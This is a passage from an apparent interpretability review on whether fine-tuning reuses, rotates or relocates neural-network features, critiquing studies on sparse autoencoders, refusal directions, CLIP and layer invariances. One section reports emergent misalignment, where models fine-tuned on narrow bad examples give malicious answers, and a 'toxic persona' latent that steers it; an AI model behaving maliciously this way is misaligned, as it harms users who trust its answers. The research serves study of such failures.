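A unit is a fixed axis of the activation space, so when it starts detecting something new, an old direction has gained a new use. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two dog detectors became detectors of horses and cows. The old and new concepts usually looked alike. In 47 of the 117 changed units they shared a shape, in 31 a texture, in 18 a colour and in 13 a type of object, while 8 showed no clear resemblance. Fine-tuning seems to have adapted what each unit already responded to. But the study scored units one at a time. If the network still represented white dogs through a combination of several units, the dog feature had rotated while its old direction gained a new use, and the study's method would detect only the new use.

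### Old dictionaries on chat models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for reuse in language models. They compared the base and chat versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of each model's depth. For each base model and depth, they trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active on each token, on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied the frozen SAEs and measured the unexplained variance, the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.

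A chat model has different weights from its base model, and people use it on different text. Galichin and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Moving the base model from pretraining text to chat conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5 per cent. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2 to 3 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of the increase therefore came from the change of text alone. Unexplained variance rose very little at either step for the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than the transferred ones, although they were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

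There is an obvious deflationary explanation for this result. If the chat model's activations are nearly identical to the base model's, any dictionary that fits one will fit the other, and we learn nothing about individual features. So Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text and kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13 per cent of tokens in early layers, 17 per cent in middle layers and 13 per cent in late layers (medians across the models). On these tokens they computed two ratios:

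Explained Ratio = MSE(a_chat, â_chat) / MSE(a_chat, a_base)

Intersection Ratio = |S_base ∩ S_chat| / |S_base ∪ S_chat|

MSE is the mean squared error between two vectors, â_chat is the frozen SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation, and S is the set of latents active on the token in each model. The Explained Ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and a value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The Intersection Ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, m shared latents give a ratio of m / (200 − m), so the two models shared about 18 to 67 active latents. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the frozen SAE's latents still describe the chat model but that different ones are active, and they call this *feature drift*.

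### How much the two ratios can show

The reported Explained Ratios are compatible with substantial new directions. Suppose the base and chat activations have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, which makes the squared distance between them 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Suppose also that 0.12 of this comes from old features switching on or off, and 0.08 from a new direction, at right angles to the rest, that the SAE misses entirely. If the SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly, its error is 0.08 and the ratio is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4, well inside the reported range.

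The ratio can also err in the other direction, because SAEs make errors on any text. In this example, an SAE that always leaves 10 per cent of the squared length unexplained would score 0.5, whatever fine-tuning had changed. The filter also makes a ratio below 1 more likely, because it keeps only tokens on which the models differ greatly, and this makes the denominator large.

A low Intersection Ratio shows that different latents fired, but it has no noise floor for comparison. If the latent ranked 100th has a value of 0.21 and the one ranked 101st has 0.20, a tiny change in the activations can swap them. This swap lowers the ratio as much as losing the strongest latent on the token. One could measure the floor by adding random noise to the base model's activations until the cosine falls to the same level, then counting the shared latents. If noise alone gave a ratio of 0.3, much of the reported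 range would be unremarkable. A stricter comparison would use a copy of the base model trained further on ordinary text. Galichin and colleagues give neither baseline.

The paper considers whether a low Intersection Ratio might only mean that the SAE describes the chat model badly, and rejects this because transferred SAEs lose only 7 to 9 per cent in reconstruction. But that figure is an average over all tokens in chat conversations, whereas the Intersection Ratio comes from the most divergent tokens in pretraining text, where the only check on reconstruction is the Explained Ratio.

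A deeper problem is that the dictionary is large enough to produce any vector in the layer's space, since it has 65,536 vectors and the layer has only a few thousand dimensions. Good reconstruction is evidence only because the number of active latents is limited to 100, and 100 is still enough to build something new. The paint manufacturer's model from the earlier examples might represent "belongs to the discontinued range" by a fixed mixture of latents for past dates, colours and withdrawal from sale. A frozen SAE would reconstruct this mixture well, and the new feature would appear as three old ones firing together.

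Galichin and colleagues would count this as reuse, since for them fine-tuning "recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones". By the definitions used here, whether it is reuse depends on what the later layers do. If they read the dates, colours and withdrawals separately, the old features have a new use. If they respond only to the complete mixture, and no direction in the earlier model had its activation profile, the mixture is a new direction built from old features. This disagreement is partly about words and partly testable. Adding the components to the activations one at a time and then together would help, because layers that read them separately should respond to each one alone.

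### The case of refusal

Galichin and colleagues also examined the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that chat models have and base models lack. Earlier research had found that one direction largely controls refusal. Galichin and colleagues estimated this direction, r, at layer 15 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions just before it starts its answer.

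If refusal reuses old features, the base model's dictionary should contain the features that make up r. To look for them, Galichin and colleagues ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful than on harmless instructions. They made one ranking from the chat model's activations and another from the base model's, took the top k latents of each, and fitted r as a weighted sum of their decoder vectors, with no negative weights.

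| Latents used | Chosen in the chat model: cosine with r | Unexplained part of r | Chosen in the base model: cosine with r | Unexplained part of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.991 | 0.01 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.912 | 0.12 | 0.987 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.811 | 0.31 | 0.902 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.738 | 0.34 | 0.882 |

Only 5 latents appeared in both lists of 64, so mostly different old latents respond to harmful requests in the base and chat models. In causal tests, the direction rebuilt from the chat list controlled refusal much better than the one rebuilt from the base list.

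A cosine of 0.51 means that the rebuilt vector accounts for 0.51² ≈ 26 per cent of the squared length of the refusal direction r. This is far above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 3 per cent. The remaining 74 per cent or so might consist of small contributions from hundreds of other old latents, of base-model features that the SAE never learned, or of a direction that fine-tuning created. Galichin and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAEs trained on the base model with more chat-like text approximated refusal directions, so features missing from the SAE probably account for some of the remainder.

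The contrast between 0.51 and 0.34 is weaker evidence than it looks. The target comes from the chat model and may itself change direction during training. Latents make the chat list by responding to the same shift in activations that defines the target, so they would fit it better even if refusal were an entirely new direction that happened to overlap with some old encoder rows. The two models also received differently formatted prompts, because a base model has no chat template, and this may partly explain why the lists overlap so little.

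The causal test shows that the rebuilt vector affects refusal. But any vector with a cosine of 0.51 to r has a sizeable component along r, so we would expect some effect whether or not the model itself produces refusal by activating those latents.

### Similar activations, different latents

Galichin and colleagues measured overlap only where the two models diverged most. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found large changes in the latents even where the activations had barely moved. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, updating all the weights. Three of the tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the fourth, tool calling (writing structured requests to other software), had 50. Chopra used frozen SAEs at layers 7, 13 and 22 (of 26) to compute latent values for each token of some held-out texts,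 before and after training. The table gives the average cosines at the end of training for the largest SAE, which had 262,144 latents.

| Training task | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: latents | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
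| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stability of the activations hides considerable change underneath. At first sight the two measurements seem to contradict each other, since the latent values are computed from the activations and nothing else. In an idealised SAE they could not come apart like this. If the dictionary vectors (the columns of D) had unit length and stood at right angles to one another, and the SAE used neither biases nor thresholds, then a = Dz and

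a · a′ = zᵀDᵀDz′ = z · z′

so the activations and the latents would have the same cosine. Real SAEs depart from this ideal in several ways, and they don't all have the same implication.

The SAE subtracts a constant vector from the activations before encoding them, whereas the raw cosine includes any constant component. Suppose 90 per cent of an activation's squared length comes from a constant component present on every token, and only 10 per cent depends on the text. If the constant component stays fixed and the text-dependent parts before and after fine-tuning have a cosine of c, the whole vectors have a cosine of 0.9 + 0.1c. For the whole vectors to have a cosine of 0.96, c has to be 0.6. If the SAE removed the constant component, the cosine between what remained before and after fine-tuning would be 0.6, which is close to the lowest figure in the table. In this case the SAE would reflect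 the change more accurately, and the raw cosine would understate a real change.

Thresholds, by contrast, exaggerate change. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 is enough to turn a latent off. Near-duplicate latents also exaggerate change. For example, a dictionary might have separate latents for pale yellow and bright yellow, with a cosine of 0.95 between their decoder vectors. If an activation switches from one to the other, the raw cosine is still 0.95, but the cosine between the latent values drops from 1 to 0.

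Chopra argues that, because the SAE's weights never change, any change in the latents must reflect a change in the model itself. That is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the change was large. Finding out would again require a random control, which Chopra doesn't report. The control would apply random changes to the original activations, scaled to give a raw cosine of 0.96. If the latent cosine also fell to about 0.56, the gap would be a property of the SAE. If it stayed at 0.9, fine-tuning must have moved the activations in directions that matter to the features.

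The size of the change in activations may not fully determine how much the latents change. At layer 22, training on refusals moved the activations slightly less than tool calling did (0.980 against 0.976, where higher values mean less change), yet it changed the latents far more (0.707 against 0.873). However, each task had its own test texts, and some texts may put more latents close to their thresholds, so this comparison can't replace the control.

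Even a real change in the latents may not mean that the model is using existing features differently. The features' directions could have rotated, or fine-tuning could have added new directions, such as the chat-only latents that crosscoder studies report.

To find which latents had changed, Chopra also computed the main directions of change in the activations, pushed the original activations along the most disruptive of these, and listed the ten latents that most often switched on or off for each direction. At layer 22, latents for programming code made up 40 per cent of the list (4 of 10) after training on sentence inference and 25 per cent (5 of 20) after school mathematics, although neither task involves programming. Chopra suggests that fine-tuning repurposes code features as general scaffolding. That would be a striking case of reuse, but the evidence comes from only a few latents.

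The claim that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers most is based on the same lists. These contain 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 because the method selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines in the table instead show much more change at layer 22.

### Features that fine-tuning turns up

The case for reuse is stronger where researchers have followed particular features and tested their effects. One such case is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from the model's pretraining, applied it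 to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and computed for each latent

Δᵢ = mean(zᵢ after fine-tuning) − mean(zᵢ before fine-tuning)

over 44 test prompts. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and added each one's decoder vector to the activations of the original GPT-4o, to see which made it misbehave. Ten latents had the strongest control over misalignment. The most effective responds to morally dubious or toxic characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent.

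Adding the latent's vector to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The first result matters most for the question of reuse because it shows that the vector already had this effect before fine-tuning. The later layers didn't have to learn to respond to it, so fine-tuning only had to make the latent more active. The latent was also consistently more active in the misaligned models than in models trained on correct advice about the same subjects, so the subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

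Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward score contains little information about how a malicious character behaves, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may be using a representation the model already has.

The search covered only the entries of an old dictionary, so it could find only old directions. A new direction that overlapped with the toxic persona latent would also have raised its activation, and subtracting the old vector would have partly weakened the new one. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and online argument would also be expected to have a direction for toxic characters. The evidence supports the claim that this direction contributes to emergent misalignment, but it doesn't establish how much else contributes.

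*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) usefully refines the method by cancelling out shifts that come only from the subject of the training data. For each subject, it takes the 200 latents with the largest remaining increases as possible causes of misalignment and the 200 with the largest decreases as possible means of reversing it. It then chooses among them using automatic descriptions, giving priority to themes such as toxicity, deception and mockery. This helps to find features that fit the persona explanation but is less suited to finding ones that don't.

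### A direction that later layers read differently

In the toxic persona case, an old feature fires more and keeps its effect. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the other kind of reuse, in which an existing direction acquires a new effect. The paper studies backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops partway through a solution ("Wait, ...") and tries another approach. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the reasoning model was a version of it fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output.

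Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model solve 300 problems and marked where it backtracked. They ran the base and reasoning models on these texts and computed a difference-of-means vector for each, using layer-10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack about as effectively as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector produced any backtracking in the base model.

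So the base model already distinguishes the moments before a change of approach just from processing the text, but its later layers don't use the distinction. The vector also doesn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", which suggests that it represents something more abstract, perhaps doubt about the argument so far.

The cosine of 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, so the feature may also have rotated somewhat. The angle could also come from sampling error, or from correlated concepts that fine-tuning made more prominent. Comparing two vectors computed from separate halves of the data within one model would show how much of the angle is noise.

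Ward and colleagues are right to present their result only as an existence proof. It concerns one pair of models. The direction is active across much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent. They think the direction is one of several signals that contribute to backtracking. Adding random noise to the activations also made the reasoning model output "wait" more often, though much less than the vector did, so part of the mechanism may respond to disturbances in general.

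### Stable features in image models

Two studies of CLIP reach similar conclusions using different methods. CLIP places images and captions in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest class description. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on CLIP's image encoder. They applied the SAE to CLIP before and after the model was adapted to 11 classification tasks, and compared the latents that were most active for each class.

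On a flower dataset, adaptation raised accuracy from 56 to 88 per cent but hardly changed which latents were most active. An average of 10.8 latents per class were highly active both before and after, and only about 0.01 entered or left the group. The exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images unlike most of the SAE's training data, where 6.9 latents per class stayed, 4.1 joined and 0.5 dropped out. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects concepts the model already recognises to the right classes.

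This clearly shows that a large gain in performance doesn't require new features. But the adaptation method, MaPLe, freezes all of CLIP's weights and learns only a few extra input tokens for the image and text encoders, rather like a prompt. The weights that write each feature into the activations therefore cannot change, so the features have little opportunity to rotate. Since the text encoder gets learned tokens too, some of the improvement may come from better class descriptions, with no change on the image side. Lim and colleagues leave full fine-tuning to future work.

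Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, did examine a CLIP model whose weights had changed. They worked with the weights directly and needed no activations. Each attention head has a matrix W that determines what it writes to the residual stream when it attends to a position, and singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels:

W = UΣVᵀ = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

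The head reads from the residual stream along direction uᵢ and writes along direction vᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Many of the writing directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as shades of red or winter scenes. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the model on flowers, pets and birds, with full updates and with LoRA, and compared the writing directions in the last four layers before and after. The directions stayed very similar in every case, and the researchers describe fine-tuning as mainly reweighting a stable set of concepts.

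However, we would expect any small update to leave the singular vectors stable. A standard result in matrix theory shows that how far a singular vector can turn depends on the size of the update relative to the gap between neighbouring singular values. If the leading values are 5, 4 and 3 and the update has size 0.1, the first vector can turn by only about 6 degrees, whatever the update contains. The update could still add a weak channel that writes something the head never wrote before, while barely affecting the leading vectors.

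Gentile and colleagues analyzed the update separately by decomposing the difference between the fine-tuned and original matrices. Most of the update's writing directions matched the subject of the training data. After training on flowers, for example, they corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". These might be existing flower features that the head now writes more strongly, or finer distinctions that the original model did not make. The descriptions come from a fixed list of concepts, so we can't tell which from them alone. The study also did not cover the MLP layers, where other changes may have occurred.

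## The view that features move to other layers

Studies that support reuse usually compare one layer of the original model with the same layer of the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had moved a feature from layer 14 to layer 8, such a comparison could miss the move or make it look like a loss. Studies that compare different layers report movement, mostly towards the input. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (Merlin, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports that the middle layers of fine-tuned image models were unaffected by many of the same changes to an image as the later layers of the original model. But the paper's measure describes whole layers rather than single features, and it can indicate movement when nothing has moved.

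### Three meanings of a feature's layer

The layer that writes a feature into the residual stream can differ from the layer where a probe reads it best, as noted earlier, and both can differ from the layer where later computation uses it. In the paint company's model, layer 6 might write yellow, a probe might read it best at layer 8, and attention heads at layer 20 might use it to choose a product. Each location needs its own test:

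| Meaning | How to find the layer |
|---|---|
| Where the network writes the feature | Cancel one layer's update at a time and see which cancellation removes the feature from the stream |
| Where the feature is most readable | Fit a probe at every layer and compare their accuracy |
| Where later computation uses the feature | Remove the feature from the stream after each layer in turn, and find the point after which removal no longer changes the output |

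If fine-tuning changes only where the model uses a feature, the outcome is reuse. For example, the model might now use the yellow feature in heads at layer 16 instead of layer 20. The feature still forms at the same layer as before, and a probe can still read it where it could before.

The layer where a probe reads a feature best can change even if the network writes the feature exactly as before, because the probe is also affected by everything else that varies at each layer. Suppose yellow contributes 1.0 along the readout direction at layer 8, where other features add variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. At layer 12 it contributes 1.2, and the standard deviation of the other variation is 0.8. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, so yellow is easier to read at layer 8. If fine-tuning then reduces the unrelated variation at layer 12 to 0.5, the ratio there rises to 2.4, and yellow seems to have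 moved four layers deeper.

The residual stream also makes a feature's move to an earlier layer look different from a move to a later one. If layer 3 takes over writing the yellow feature, the feature is already in the stream at layer 8, and an old probe there may work as well as before. If layer 10 takes over instead, the feature is missing at layer 8 and the probe fails. An auditor who checks only layer 8 would probably miss the first move and mistake the second for collapse.

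This depends on later layers passing the feature on unchanged, which they often do. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Lerner, Balcells and colleagues) compared SAE latents in adjacent layers of language models and found that many pass through from one layer to the next. Others approximate logical combinations of earlier latents, such as "A and B" or "A but not B", and some become more specialised with depth. So a feature written at an earlier layer after fine-tuning may reach its old layer intact or as part of a more specific feature.

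### Measuring movement with invariances

Merlin and colleagues studied vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as tokens. Their main model had 12 layers and had learned to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it on smaller image collections for either classification, where the model had to name the object in the image, or reconstruction, where a decoder had to rebuild the image from the model's activations.

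They then compared the *invariances* of the layers, meaning the changes to an input that leave a layer's activations almost the same. A layer that ignores the background of a photograph, for instance, is invariant to a change of background. Their measure, *similarity through inverted representations* (STIR), came from earlier work by Nanda and others. To compare layer i of the pretrained model (pt) with layer j of the fine-tuned one (ft), they took 500 images, X. For each, they used 50 steps of optimisation to construct a second image that layer i of the pretrained model represented in nearly the same way. They ran both sets of images through layer j of the fine-tuned model and measured how similar the two results were:

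STIR(ft_j | pt_i) = S(ft_j(X), ft_j(X′))

X′ is the set of constructed images, and S is a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score is high if layer j of the fine-tuned model also ignores the differences that layer i of the pretrained model ignored. S compares two results from the same layer, so the method is suitable for comparing layers at different depths, even if they use different feature directions for the same concept.

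From these scores, they calculated the *Invariance Flow* from layer i to layer j:

Flow(i → j) = STIR(ft_j | pt_i) − STIR(ft_i | pt_i)

The flow from layer i to layer j is positive if, after fine-tuning, layer j shares more of the invariances layer i had before fine-tuning than layer i does. Merlin and colleagues call a positive flow compression if it goes to an earlier layer and expansion if it goes to a deeper one.

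After fine-tuning for classification on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pretrained layers 6 to 12 corresponded most closely to fine-tuned layers 4 to 8. Fine-tuning for reconstruction also produced compression, into fine-tuned layers 3 to 6. The paper gives the corresponding pretrained layers as 4 to 11 in the text and 6 to 12 in a caption, but the direction is the same either way. Unlike classification, reconstruction also produced some expansion, from pretrained layers 1 and 2 to fine-tuned layers 2 to 6. Results on the related CIFAR-100 collection were similar.

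Merlin and colleagues suggest that compression leaves room in the later layers for what the new task requires. They explain expansion by the need for local detail. A classifier can discard the exact position of an edge, but a model that rebuilds the image needs that information in later layers. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend on the old invariances having actually moved to new layers.

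### Whether anything arrived

The flow formula compares two layers of the fine-tuned model, so it can't show what layer j was like before. Layer j may have shared these invariances all along. A test of arrival has to compare layer j with its own earlier state:

Arrival(i → j) = STIR(ft_j | pt_i) − STIR(pt_j | pt_i)

The flow can be rewritten to show how much of it is arrival. Let Loss(i) = 1 − STIR(ft_i | pt_i), the extent to which layer i has lost its own invariances, and let Gap(i, j) = 1 − STIR(pt_j | pt_i), the extent to which layer j lacked them at the start. Then

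Flow(i → j) = Arrival(i → j) + Loss(i) − Gap(i, j)

Suppose that before fine-tuning, layer 6 already shares most of layer 10's invariances, with a STIR of 0.7, so the gap is 0.3. Fine-tuning doesn't change layer 6, so the arrival is zero. But it does change layer 10, whose STIR with its original version falls to 0.5, a loss of 0.5. The flow from layer 10 to layer 6 is then 0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which looks like compression even though layer 6 hasn't changed.

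This may have happened in the experiments. After classification fine-tuning, the loss in each layer fell until about layer 5 and then rose with depth. Layers 6 to 12, from which invariances supposedly moved, are therefore where growing loss would raise the flow even without any movement. Merlin and colleagues could settle the matter with their formula for forgetting, which gives the arrival with its sign reversed when applied to two different layers. But they report it only for each layer compared with itself, where it measures loss.

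The case for expansion is even weaker. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so two images that produce identical activations throughout layer 2 must also produce identical activations at every later layer of the same model. The constructed images match only approximately, and later layers can magnify small differences, but a close match would put STIR(pt_j | pt_i) near 1 whenever j is deeper than i. Layer j would then already have nearly all of layer i's invariances before fine-tuning, so almost none could arrive during it. In that case, a positive flow from layer 1 to layer 4 mainly shows that layer 4 has kept more of the old invariances than layer 1 has.

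Even if one layer's old invariance appeared at another layer after fine-tuning, that would not prove that a feature had moved, because an invariance is something a layer ignores, while a feature is something it represents. Suppose layer 9 of the original model ignored the backgrounds of photographs and layer 5 still represented them. If fine-tuning removes the background features from layer 5, layer 5 gains an invariance that layer 9 had. But the feature for a dog's face may still form at layer 9. Layer 5 has lost some features, which is collapse. To show that the dog's face feature had moved, a study would also need to find it at layer 5.

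The measure also needs a noise floor. The optimisation tailors each constructed image to the exact weights of one pretrained layer, so even a slight change in those weights might break the match. Merlin and colleagues repeated the STIR calculation three times, which accounts for variation in the choice of images. They could test the sensitivity to weight changes by comparing the pretrained model to a copy with small random changes to its weights.

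Their training curves also suggest that comparing a model only at the start and end of fine-tuning could miss features that moved temporarily. During classification fine-tuning, the changes in the later layers peaked in early epochs (passes through the training images) and then partly subsided.

### Movement during training from scratch

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed individual latents rather than whole layers. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet from random weights for 300 epochs. At many points during training, they trained a separate SAE with 960 latents on each layer's activations for a special token that collects information about the whole image.

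For any latent, they could then draw a map with epochs along one axis and layers along the other. Each cell shows how closely a feature at that epoch and layer matches the latent's activation profile. They calculated two scores for each cell, one using the latent's own SAE as a frozen dictionary and one using the best-matching latent in the SAE trained at that epoch and layer, and kept the higher score. Each method can miss features that the other finds.

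To turn the map into a position, Järve and colleagues discarded weak matches and took a weighted average of the remaining layers at each epoch:

centre(t) = Σ_ℓ ℓ · P_ℓ(t), where P_ℓ(t) = exp(S_ℓ(t)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(t))

S_ℓ(t) is the match score at layer ℓ and epoch t, and both sums include only layers whose score exceeds half the latent's second-highest score anywhere on the map. The *signed drift* is the centre over the last 5 per cent of the epochs in which the feature is active, minus the centre over the first 5 per cent. A negative drift means movement towards the input. A latent counted as migratory if it drifted by more than one layer and did not spread over too many layers at once.

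Most movement was towards the input. For latents taken from some early layers and epochs, the average drift reached about 2.5 layers in that direction. No more than 4 per cent of the latents from any starting point moved to deeper layers. Movement in both directions happened mostly early in training. Latents taken from epoch 1 typically moved from around layers 3–5 to around layers 1–3. A second run, on a smaller dataset with ten broad classes, showed the same general pattern, although more of the movement towards the input occurred in the later layers.

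The centre is sensitive to the threshold. A latent with a top score of 0.8 at layer 8 and a score of 0.39 at layer 5, just below its threshold of 0.4, has a centre of exactly 8. If the score at layer 5 rises to 0.41, that layer enters the average with about two-thirds of the weight of layer 8, and the centre drops to 6.8. A lasting increase of 0.02 would be enough to classify the latent as migratory, although it would still be much more detectable at layer 8 than at layer 5.

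The residual stream can also shift a feature's centre without the feature leaving any layer. A feature might at first be detectable only at layers 10 and 11, with a centre of 10.5. If layer 6 starts to write it and the stream carries it forward, it becomes detectable at layers 6 to 11, and the centre moves to 8.5. The feature now forms earlier, so in one sense it has relocated, but it is still available at layers 10 and 11. Many features that spread forward would probably not count as migratory under the rules, because a latent that is equally detectable at four or more layers for most of its life is classified as spread instead.

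These problems affect the size of the reported movement more than its direction. But the study used one training run for each dataset and one SAE for each epoch and layer, and Järve and colleagues acknowledge that stronger claims would need several random seeds. The averages are also distorted at the first and last layers, where latents can move in only one direction. Measurement error alone would make latents from the first layer appear to move deeper and latents from the last layer appear to move towards the input, as both did after the first epoch.

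The larger limitation is that Järve and colleagues studied a network trained from random weights and left fine-tuning to future work. Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already settled, so it may be more like the end of their training run, when little moved, than the beginning. Fine-tuning on a very different task could make features move again. The two kinds of training also seem to affect different depths, since the deeper layers settled first and most firmly in this study but often change most in fine-tuning studies.

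### Large changes in late layers

Studies often find that fine-tuning changes deeper layers most, but this doesn't show that features move between layers. If fine-tuning rotates every feature at layer 12 and leaves layers 1 to 11 unchanged, the change is concentrated at the end of the network, but no feature has changed layer. Conversely, a feature could move from layer 9 to layer 5 without much effect on any layer's average activations.

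*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) shows how easy it is to confuse the two ideas. Nadipalli fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, to classify film reviews, reviews of the Spotify app and news headlines. For each layer, he averaged the activations over a dataset and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages before and after fine-tuning. The similarity was close to 1 in the first layers and fell with depth, most sharply after layer 10. Fine-tuning the model to sort headlines by topic changed it more than either review task did. Nadipalli concludes that early layers keep general features and late layers specialise.

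A cosine between two averages doesn't identify which features are present. A layer's average could stay the same even if half its features were replaced, or shift with every feature still present because one of them fires more often. Nadipalli therefore also trained SAEs at layers 3, 6 and 12 of the original and fine-tuned models and examined the three latents in each whose activations varied most.

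At layer 3, the original model's latents responded mainly to articles, prepositions and similar words. After fine-tuning on film reviews, they responded to words such as "cast", "plot" and "director", and their values reflected whether a review was positive. This seems a larger change than the cosine near 1 would suggest. The sentiment feature may have moved between layers, if the original model formed it at layer 6 or later and the fine-tuned model formed it at layer 3. But a weak sentiment feature could equally have existed at layer 3 from the start and strengthened until it ranked among the top three. The SAEs were also trained separately, so different latents could have reached the top three by chance. Comparing the activation profile of the fine-tuned model's layer-3 sentiment latent with those of all latents at layers 3, 6 and 12 of the original model would help decide between these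 explanations.

Merlin and colleagues give another reason not to equate similar activations with unchanged layers. In their image classifiers, a standard similarity score showed almost no change in the first layers, but STIR showed that these layers gained and lost invariances about as much as the last ones. The researchers suggest that early layers had to adapt to a new kind of image. STIR has no noise floor here either, so part of the difference may come from the constructed images.

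Probing each layer before and after fine-tuning addresses the question more directly, and the movement seems to go the other way. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) took a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the class of an image. They then fine-tuned the model on the same classes and repeated the test. The four datasets were flowers, CIFAR-10 and two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, one with altered contrast and one with speckle noise.

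Before fine-tuning, the last layers did well on datasets close to the pretraining images, but intermediate layers became more useful as the images differed more from those used in pretraining. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the end of the network on all four datasets. On datasets where an intermediate layer had been best, the layer with the highest accuracy was therefore deeper than before.

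This does not contradict the compression that Merlin and colleagues report, because the two studies measure different things. A probe for class labels such as "dog" or "lorry" can draw on many features at once, and its accuracy reflects all of them. The peak in accuracy can also move without anything leaving the old layer. If accuracy at layer 8 stays at 90 per cent while accuracy at layer 12 rises from 85 to 97, layer 12 becomes the best layer. A rise like this is expected, because fine-tuning trains the last layer so that a classifier can predict these labels from it.

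Odonnat and colleagues also found that the best layer depends on the images. In a separate experiment with 15 vision models, they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best place to read the class moved closer to the input, although the models' weights never changed. A study that tested the original model on general images and the fine-tuned model on specialised ones could therefore find a shift between layers caused entirely by the difference in images.

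Results can also differ between parts of the same layer. Across 270 combinations of vision model and dataset, the best place to read the class was just after the nonlinear step inside the MLP in about 65 per cent of cases. The residual stream at the end of a layer was best in only 6 per cent. In language models, the best results usually came from the normalised input to the MLP, about 70 per cent of the way through Qwen3 models and about halfway through Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Comparing depths before and after fine-tuning therefore requires using the same point within each layer, as well as the same inputs.

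### Circuits that stay in place

Some of the best evidence against widespread movement between layers comes from research on *circuits*, the sets of attention heads and MLPs that together perform a task. Each head belongs to a fixed layer, so if fine-tuning moved the relevant features to other layers, the original heads should no longer be enough to perform the task.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this with entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where things are. After reading that the brush is in box A and the roller is in box B, a model should be able to complete "Box B contains the". Versions of the language model Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic were much better at this than the original. Prakash and colleagues identified the circuit that the original model used, then tested the same components in the fine-tuned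 versions. The circuit accounted for most of the performance there too, and in the fine-tuned models it outperformed the complete original model.

They also transferred activations from the fine-tuned models into the corresponding components of the original and found that most of the improvement came from better handling of information about the position of the correct object. The features therefore seem to have stayed in the same components and become more useful, as the reuse view predicts.

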